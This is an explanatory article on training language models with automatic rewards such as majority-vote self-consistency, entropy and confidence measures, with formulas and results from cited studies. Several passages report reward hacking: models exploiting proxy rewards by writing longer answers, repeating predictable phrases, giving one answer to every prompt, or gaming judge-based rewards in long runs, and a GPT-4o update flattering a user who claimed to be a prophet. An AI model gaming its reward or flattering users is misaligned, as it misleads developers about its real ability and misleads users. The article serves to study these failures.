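# Training Language Models on Automatic Rewards Without Human Feedback: Self-Consistency, Logical Validity and Information-Theoretic Measures

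## What these rewards replace and what they are meant to measure

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by adjusting its parameters over an enormous collection of documents. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, tell the truth or decline dangerous requests. Developers add these behaviors in a later stage called post-training. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

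The scores used to train language models usually come from people, or from comparison with answers that people already know to be right. Both sources cost money, and neither is available when the task is hard enough. A newer group of methods uses scores that a computer can work out without either. The computer might count how often the model's own answers agree, measure how confident the model is, or run a proof checker over the reasoning. Agreement and confidence are proxy rewards, which are quantities that training maximises in place of the property that developers want. They are useful only if they stay correlated with that property as training increases them.

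### From a score to an update

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Each round of training samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the policy for a given prompt. It gives each rollout a score r, then adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) finds it remarkable that gains from such a simple loop carry over to questions the model has never seen.

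A now common way of measuring "above average" comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. For a group of G rollouts, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where r̄ is the average of the group's G scores and s_r is their standard deviation.

The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes a rollout more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Suppose two rollouts out of eight score 1 and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score, but this method uses the group average instead. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to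 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however many of the rollouts were wrong. When only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 because the formula divides by the standard deviation, and Lambert describes variants that drop the division for this reason. The formula treats r the same way wherever it came from, so if seven rollouts share a wrong answer and a faulty score gives each of them a 1 and the correct rollout a 0, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

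A second term holds the policy near its starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model found unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty is blunt, since it charges for every departure from the old behaviour, including the improvements.

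### People and answer keys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns people's comparisons into scores. The best-known early example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the outputs of OpenAI's language models. The ranking data covered 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The usual loss for this is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Once trained, the reward model can score rollouts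 without anyone reading them. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

The other usual source of reward is a gold label, a trusted correct answer from outside the model. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, unit tests can run a function that should produce Fibonacci numbers and check whether the tenth is 55. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), drove the reasoning models of 2025. It needs no learned reward model, but it checks only the final result, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning gets the full reward.

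Human comparisons are expensive, but estimates of their cost vary. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $1.30 per comparison, calculated by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset by its size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70, from a project in which fewer than 20 annotators worked for roughly nine months. When models both write and label a comparison, it costs one or two cents.

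Lower cost alone does not justify replacing people, however. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data gave better results than human data at every matched budget, but that its benefit levelled off within a few hundred dollars. Results from human data kept improving, and at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three base models, though on summarisation for none. A language model graded the outputs, and it may favour text that other language models rate highly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought almost no improvement, while most of the gain came from the couple of percent of the data that people had checked.

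Human labels are also noisy. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team judged the same 50 pairs of responses for each task. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs, while random choices would agree about half the time. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but an earlier Anthropic study reported 63% agreement, which falls between these two figures.

Spending more on human feedback doesn't overcome the limits of evaluators' competence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from a system that outperforms them. Answer keys have a similar limit. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable gold labels become steadily harder to obtain as models reach expert level in specialised fields. Most requests people make to a chatbot have no answer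 key at all.

### Judges and rankings without a human labeller

The immediate predecessors of today's automatic rewards kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the person who compares responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with the judgments of a language model given about ten short written principles, while keeping human labels for helpfulness. The model first criticises and rewrites its own responses to harmful requests, and trains on the rewritten versions. It then uses a principle to pick the better response from each of many pairs. These picks train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

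Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, also did without a judge. They sampled answers to the same question from base models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, after showing each model one to five sample conversations, and assumed that the bigger model with the better prompt had written the better answer. They trained the reward model on that ranking. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used one model and two prompts, which were identical except that one asked for a harmless response, for example, and the other for a harmful one. They treated the response to the first prompt as the preferred one.

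When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the training data, human raters gave the RLCD policy 5.62 for harmlessness and gave 3.38 to a policy trained on that model's own judgements. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 4.71 and 4.29. The most likely explanation is that the small model was a poor judge, and that labelling by prompt made less difference once the judge improved.

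As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. A model makes the same mistake every time, and a model trained on its judgments learns that mistake. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge vote 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of the votes on helpfulness matched the judge's own majority. They warn that this consistency does not show that the judge reflects human preferences. Much of the dispute over automatic rewards is about the same difference between consistency and correctness.

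### The automatic rewards

Agreement rewards are computed by sampling several rollouts for one prompt and favouring those that match the rest. The simplest method is a majority vote on the final answer, with the model's winning answer used as a pseudo-label in place of a gold label. Confidence rewards are computed from the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own tokens, without comparing rollouts. They favour low entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

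Logical consistency means that a model's separate answers don't contradict each other. A model that ranks essay A above B, B above C and C above A is inconsistent, and a program can detect this without knowing which essay is best. Logical validity applies to the steps within a single argument. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid even though its first premise is false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, but a proof checker verifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises it is given.

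The last family comes from information theory. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy. A reward of this kind might favour responses that reveal which written principle the model was following. A closely related measure, mutual predictability, is how well a model can infer each label in a set from all the others.

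Rewards also differ, across these families, in where the signal comes from. He et al. separate intrinsic rewards, which a program computes entirely from the model's own outputs or probabilities, from external rewards, which need no human label but depend on something outside the model, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a body of text. They expect external rewards to go further, because a proof checker does not get worse at checking as the policy changes. That is true of the checker, but someone still has to state the problem in a form it can read.

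A second language model also counts as external. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response according to the probability a separate model assigns to it, and argue that the policy therefore cannot raise its score merely by being consistent with itself. The policy could still learn to write whatever the other model rates as probable. AI judges are harder to classify as internal or external, since the judge in Constitutional AI was a language model of the same family but applied principles that people had written.

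### What stays in human hands

"Without human feedback" means that no person labels individual responses during training, but the methods still depend on a good deal of human judgement. People choose the prompts and set β, the length limit and the answer format. The harmful requests that Bai and colleagues used came from crowdworkers who were trying to elicit harmful responses from earlier models. Kim and colleagues relied on 14 human-written conversations and on a filter that they trained on 20,000 comparisons from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site whose users vote on answers. Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness alone.

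People also choose the principles. Bai et al. admit that they picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and observe that anyone who deploys a general AI system is choosing some principles for it, whether or not they write them down. People also supply the final check. He et al. could tell whether label-free training had worked only by testing on competition problems with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which takes its rewards from a model's written judgements, found that the model being trained learned to exploit those rewards when training ran long, and recommends stopping early or mixing in a few gold labels. Deciding when to stop also requires some outside measure of quality.

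### Judging a proxy

We can assess any of these rewards by asking what it computes, what property it should stand for, what assumption links the two, and how a model could most easily score well without the property. In Kim and colleagues' ranking, the score measures resemblance to the output of a larger, better-prompted model and should stand for a helpful, honest and harmless answer. This assumes that larger models with better prompts give better answers, which Kim and colleagues concede is often wrong for a particular pair. The easiest way to score well without the property is to write longer answers, because the better answers also tended to be longer. They anticipated this and designed a filter to keep the reward model from simply learning to favour long answers.

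The last of the four matters most, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores and shortcuts are the easiest way to reach them. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning this is called reward hacking, where the proxy rises while the property it is meant to measure stays the same or declines. Human feedback does not protect against this. Lambert recalls that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and notes that preference data can reinforce this sort of flattery by giving too much weight to support relative to accuracy. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable with a learned reward model, and much less of a problem where a program checks the answer.

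"Aligned behaviour" covers at least four targets: giving correct answers, being truthful (which includes admitting uncertainty), avoiding harm, and following stated principles. A model can easily meet one and miss another. An assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything is harmless but useless, and a model can faithfully follow a bad principle. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have matched the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, and even training on that one reward improved some behaviours more than others. Their model made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the source text was given (21% against 41%), produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, and showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

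Kim and colleagues saw a similar split. Reinforcement learning on their synthetic reward raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 31.5% to 38.0%. On a separate benchmark, helpfulness and harmlessness rose, but honesty fell from 65.6% to 62.3%. That benchmark has only 221 items across four categories, so the drop in honesty is about two questions, and the gains in the other two categories are no bigger. The TruthfulQA result is more reliable because it is based on 817 questions.

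## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Researchers used agreement among a model's answers to choose a final answer before they used it as a reward. A language model normally solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning once, taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. Without further training, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

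In one problem used by Wang and colleagues, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution subtracted only the 20 and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached 25, one by subtracting both numbers from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. They also found that accuracy rose with the share of samples that gave the most common answer, so this share can serve as a rough estimate of confidence.

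### When a majority is evidence

The usual justification is the arithmetic of juries. If each of N samples is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and N is odd, then

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for p above 0.5, where the result approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.6, nine samples produce a correct majority 73% of the time and 101 samples about 98%. With p = 0.4, the figures are 27% and about 2%, so extra samples make a wrong result more likely.

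With enough samples, a vote returns the model's most probable answer, so the correct answer can win even when p is well below one half. It only has to be more probable than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over dozens of different mistakes. The correct answer wins almost any large vote. If 40% of the samples share one mistake, the correct answer loses almost any large vote, even though the model still gives it 30% of the time.

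The independence assumption holds for one prompt and fixed parameters, where the samples are independent draws. Across a set of questions, the samples' correctness is correlated, because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. Two models that are each right 60% of the time on average can therefore gain very different amounts from voting. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, voting over 101 samples raises its accuracy to about 98%. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and always makes the same mistake on each of the others, voting leaves it at 60% however many samples it draws. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation, over the whole set of questions, between the correctness of two samples for the same question. Then N samples steady the vote only as much as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones would, so at ρ = 0.2, 64 samples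 are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Wang and colleagues' curves usually levelled off after a small number of samples, which suggests that the model repeats many of the remaining errors. Nobody has a general way to know in advance which questions will produce these repeated errors. As recently as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted the lack of a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

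### Training on the majority answer

Voting over 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, so an obvious next step is to train the model to give the winning answer the first time. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM, kept every solution that ended in the most common answer, right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model on them. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that voting had achieved before training. Voting with the trained model reached 82.1%.

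Training on the bare answers without the reasoning gave only 61.6%, so most of the gain came from the worked solutions. The method also happens to limit the influence of wrong answers. A winning answer with 30 of the 32 votes contributes 30 solutions to the training data, while one with five votes contributes five, and Huang and colleagues found that wrong winners tended to have fewer votes. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, probably because the model's answers had become less varied, an early sign of later problems.

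This training copies popular answers but does nothing to discourage unpopular ones. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used both. From eight solutions to a problem they paired one with the most votes, y⁺, against one with the fewest, y⁻, and dropped the problem if the winner had less than half the votes. They then trained on the pairs with a weighted form of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its main term is

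$$-w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where π_ref is the policy from the start of the round. The loss falls as the popular solution gains probability relative to the unpopular one. The weight w is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, so a pair with seven votes against one counts six times as much as a pair with four against three.

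After two rounds, the greedy accuracy of Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. Similar training with gold labels reached 64.3% and 20.3%. Prasad and colleagues also reran the fine-tuning method of Huang and colleagues, which doesn't use rejected answers, on the same model. It reached 56.7% and 17.0%, so training on rejected answers seems to help.

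Prasad and colleagues also measured how well vote share predicts correctness, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With eight samples, the correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on the harder MATH. With two samples, it was 0.39 on GSM8K. On a set of logic-grid puzzles, training raised accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from easy puzzles, which rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. Accuracy on hard puzzles, where the model almost never found a correct solution that agreement could pick out, went from 0.4% to 2.5%.

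Requiring a larger majority produces more reliable preference pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, as the required vote share rose from 10% to 70%, the accuracy gap between preferred and rejected solutions widened from 18 to 68 points, but the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to under 700. The researchers found that a threshold of one half worked best by testing on about 800 problems with known answers, so the procedure used gold labels, though the reward did not.

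### Majority vote as a reward

Both of these methods collect votes, train for a while, and then either stop or start another round. In reinforcement learning, the policy votes afresh at every update. The majority-vote reward for rollout i with final answer aᵢ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\left[a_i = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]\right]$$

which is 1 for a match with the commonest answer and 0 otherwise. Two groups published it within about a month of each other.

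*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the policy generated 64 rollouts for the majority vote, and the group-relative update used 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, improved from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Its learning curve on MATH-500 came close to that of a run trained on the correct answers to the same questions. A general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

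Surprisingly, training made the majority vote itself more accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. It would have stayed the same if the policy had only learned to give its original majority answers. As the model improved during training, so did the pseudo-labels produced by its votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) tries to explain this result.

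Training on test questions leaves open whether the model has learned anything general. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward to separate training problems, with 32 rollouts each, and tested on three held-out competition sets. Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as fast as it did with gold labels, and its best score was roughly double its score before training. With two of the three training sets, the best score matched the one from gold-label training. With the third, a collection of some 17,000 competition-style problems, the score reached about 75% of the gold-label result and then declined.

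Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can maximise this reward by giving the same answer to every prompt. Long training runs tend to become unstable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only model that stayed stable under prolonged training with majority-vote rewards.

### Eight rollouts with a wrong majority

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and of eight rollouts, four answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. Majority vote gives each 12 a reward of 1 and every other rollout 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each 12 gets an advantage of +1 and every other rollout −1. With a gold label, the three 15s would get the reward of 1 instead. The mean would be 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each 15 would get an advantage of +1.29 and every other rollout −0.77.

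Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use a graded reward, which they call EMPO. Each rollout earns the share of the group that gave the same answer, here 0.5, 0.375 or 0.125. The second-placed answer therefore keeps some credit, until the normalisation within the group takes it away again:

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote advantage | Gold advantage | Graded reward | Graded advantage |
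|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 | 0.500 | +0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

The graded reward does less damage to the correct answer than majority vote does, but it still pushes the model in the wrong direction. It penalizes the 9 most because that answer is the least common. Prasad and colleagues' method would pair a 12 against the 9 with a weight of 0.375 and leave the 15s out of the comparison, which is the mildest outcome in this case. None of these methods can do better on this prompt alone, because the counts 4, 3 and 1 are the same whichever answer is correct. If training continues in the same direction, the popular wrong answer gets more votes each round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to break this loop by checking answers with an outside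 tool.

The method can still work on hard problems because many rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "Lucky Hit". The model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gets a reward of 0. In the eight-rollout example, the mistakes are concentrated, so only the answer 9 gets the correct reward.

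The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal, though. If 32 rollouts are all wrong and five of them share the most common answer, the reward is correct for the other 27. But the group formula gives each of the five an advantage of +2.32 and each of the others only −0.43, so the strongest push is still towards a wrong answer.

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each update adds up the gradients from many prompts, and all of them change the same parameters. The gradients from wrong majorities on unrelated problems point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the useful part of the signal accumulates. On the five models they examined, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the gold-label update, within measurement error. The 15s might therefore win the vote in the end because of what the model learns from other problems. By the same reasoning,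 the method should fail when many prompts share an error, as with a widespread misconception. Even in their experiments, training on gold labels gave better results.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can see that two rollouts both end in 15. For answers in words, Zhang and colleagues group the rollouts into clusters with the same meaning and reward each rollout with its cluster's share, |c|/G, where |c| is the size of the cluster and G is the number of rollouts. The aim is to lower the semantic entropy

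$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c), \qquad p(c) \approx |c|/G$$

which is zero when every rollout means the same thing. They skip prompts where H is very high, since the winner is then unreliable, and prompts where it is already very low, to avoid making the model overconfident.

For mathematics, pattern matching is enough to cluster the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% when trained on gold labels. For questions in science, economics and other fields, a small language model decided whether two final answers were equivalent. A general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% when trained on gold labels.

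These gains look smaller beside a better baseline. The same general model scored 46.8% on MMLU-Pro without training when it was shown five worked examples. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter version from 6.8% to 34.1%, but five examples alone raised it to 35.3%. Much of what the untrained models lacked was probably the habit of finishing a solution and stating the answer in the expected form, which agreement rewards can teach.

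The same doubt applies to the mathematics results. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7% in Zuo and colleagues' tests on MATH problems and 64.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt and greedy decoding. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Better arithmetic alone would not produce both changes. Users would see more right answers, but the improvement is weaker evidence of new mathematical ability than it seems.

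### What counts as the same answer

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Wang et al. took the first number after the words "The answer is" and restricted their method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. He et al. argue that all agreement rewards are limited in this way, because many ordinary tasks have no suitable way to extract an answer and no rule for comparing two answers.

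Grouping answers by meaning relaxes this restriction less than expected. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions that contained "prove" or "proof" or had a reference answer longer than 128 characters. They clustered responses by their final answers alone, ignoring the reasoning. An earlier attempt with a weaker clustering model led to frequent reward hacking, and the replacement that worked had undergone supervised training. They argue that this model determines only whether two answers match, not which is better. That is fair, but the reward now depends on which answers a second model classifies as equivalent.

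Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when there are few possible answers. Wrong solutions to a numerical question can give almost any number, so they would agree only by coincidence, whereas wrong solutions to a four-option question often pick the same option. This may partly explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such small changes on GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test, where the scores of their six main models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. The difficulty of the questions may also be a reason. As with gold labels, a right answer can also be reached by bad reasoning. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM correctly answered no in two samples, one of which relied on inaccurate population figures.

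Comparing a model's answers with one another fails for open-ended writing. Eight requests for a short story produce eight different stories, so each forms its own cluster, every rollout gets a reward of 1/8 and all the advantages are zero. Grouping stories by theme would produce nonzero advantages, but it would reward the most common theme and give an original story the lowest score. Factual prose is also hard to compare. If eight biographies give the same birth year and each adds a different invented anecdote, comparing only the birth year rewards all eight. If only two of eight answers to a medical question mention a dangerous drug interaction, a vote on the main recommendation ignores the warning, while a comparison of the full meaning treats those two answers as outliers.

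## Rewarding confidence and low entropy

Majority voting works only when a program can check whether two answers match. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities that the policy already computes as it writes, so it also applies to code and essays. This approach assumes that a capable model is right more often when it is confident.

The idea is about twenty years old. He and colleagues trace it to classifiers with few labelled examples and to low-density separation, the principle that the boundary between two classes should not run through a region crowded with examples. Suppose a classifier has ten labelled photographs of cats and dogs and ten thousand unlabelled ones. A photograph near the boundary gets a prediction close to 50–50, which has high entropy. Penalising the entropy of predictions on the unlabelled photographs moves the boundary into a gap between examples, and accuracy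 rises if that gap separates cats from dogs. Later researchers dropped the labelled examples and minimised entropy alone to adapt a finished classifier to new images. *The Entropy Enigma* found that this raises accuracy for a few steps and then lowers it. At first the classifier represents the new images much like its training images, but after many steps it represents them very differently.

Unlike an image classifier, which is given its images, a language model writes the text on which its confidence is measured. It can therefore increase its reward either by becoming more confident in its solutions or by writing text that is easy to be confident about.

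### Five formulas

Let π_t be the policy's distribution over the next token at position t, p_t the probability the policy gave the sampled token, T the response length and V the vocabulary size.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. This is the average divergence between the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability, and π_t:

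$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\,\pi_t(j)\big)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two rewards under the name EM-RL, one based on the log-probability of the sampled tokens and one on the entropy of each π_t. The RENT method also uses token entropy. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) presents RLSC, which rewards the probability of the whole response. RLSF, from *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), uses the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the final answer only.

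These measures can rank two predictions differently by confidence. For example, over a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution P = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) puts most of its probability on one token, while Q = (0.5, 0.49, 0.009, 0.001) splits nearly all of it between two. The table gives each measure's value at a single position. If a measure depends on which token the policy samples, the value is an average over the possible samples. Higher values always mean more confidence.

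| Reward | Formula | Method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | as above | Intuitor | 0.90 | 1.87 |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | RENT, EM-RL | −0.59 | −0.75 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | EM-RL | −0.59 | −0.75 |
| Whole-sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | RLSC | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Top-two gap | mean of largest minus second-largest probability | RLSF | 0.80 | 0.01 |

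Self-certainty differs from the other measures because it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however improbable. Q scores well on self-certainty because it gives two tokens almost no probability, even though it favors neither of the other two. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so the two improbable tokens hardly count. A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of the self-certainty score comes from tokens that the policy would never sample.

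Self-certainty and token entropy also don't depend on which token the policy picks. Suppose the whole response is one token, and the policy gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Every rollout gets the same self-certainty and the same entropy, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With log-probability as the reward, "yes" gets −0.51 and "no" gets −0.92, so training pushes the policy towards "yes". In a longer response, self-certainty and entropy rewards favour rollouts whose earlier tokens led into text where the next token was easy to predict, which might be a carefully explained solution or the same phrase repeated over and over.

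The average RLSC reward over the policy's own responses is Σ π(y|x)², the probability that two independent samples are identical. Li and colleagues arrived at this formula by asking how majority voting changes the distribution of responses. Unlike majority voting, which compares only final answers, the formula compares whole texts, so two correct solutions with different wording count as a disagreement.

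### Gains in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH without using the answers, and compared Intuitor with the same group-relative update run on gold labels. They also tested each model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to see whether the training carried over. The scores are percentages:

| Model | MATH, before | MATH, gold | MATH, Intuitor | Code, before | Code, gold | Code, Intuitor |
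|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Intuitor trails training on gold labels by at most three points on MATH and 3.6 points on GSM8K. It also improves faster at first, with the 3-billion-parameter model scoring 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates, against 75.8% with gold labels. One likely reason is that gold labels give no signal when every rollout for a problem is right or every one is wrong, whereas confidence scores almost always differ a little. The drawback is that confidence rewards keep changing the model even after all the rollouts give the same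 answer. Majority-vote advantages fall to zero at that point, but dividing by the standard deviation of the confidence scores turns even tiny differences between them into full-sized advantages.

The claim that Intuitor transfers better to code is weaker than it looks, because it rests mostly on the two smallest models. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the difference on LiveCodeBench is at most one point, though Intuitor keeps a lead of about four points on a second test, in which models predict the output of a short program. The 3-billion-parameter result also depends on the KL coefficient β. With no KL penalty, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, lower than before training. Some of the improvement came from the model starting to attempt the task at all. In one example, the untrained model copied the placeholder comment where its code should have gone, and it still did so after 20 updates.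 By update 40, it explained its approach first and then wrote a correct program.

Agarwal and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with EM-RL worked about as well as training on 60,000 labelled examples, and better on LeetCode programming problems and two of the mathematics sets. They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the model's output scores as it wrote each token. With that adjustment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The adjustment changed no parameters, so the model must already have been able to solve these problems.

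The gains on Llama-3.1-8B were smaller, which they attribute to a weaker starting model. Qwen2.5 did poorly on a task that requires reasoning about individual people's values, and entropy minimisation brought no improvement. They conclude that the method suits tasks where confidence correlates with correctness, and is less suited to aligning a model with human values.

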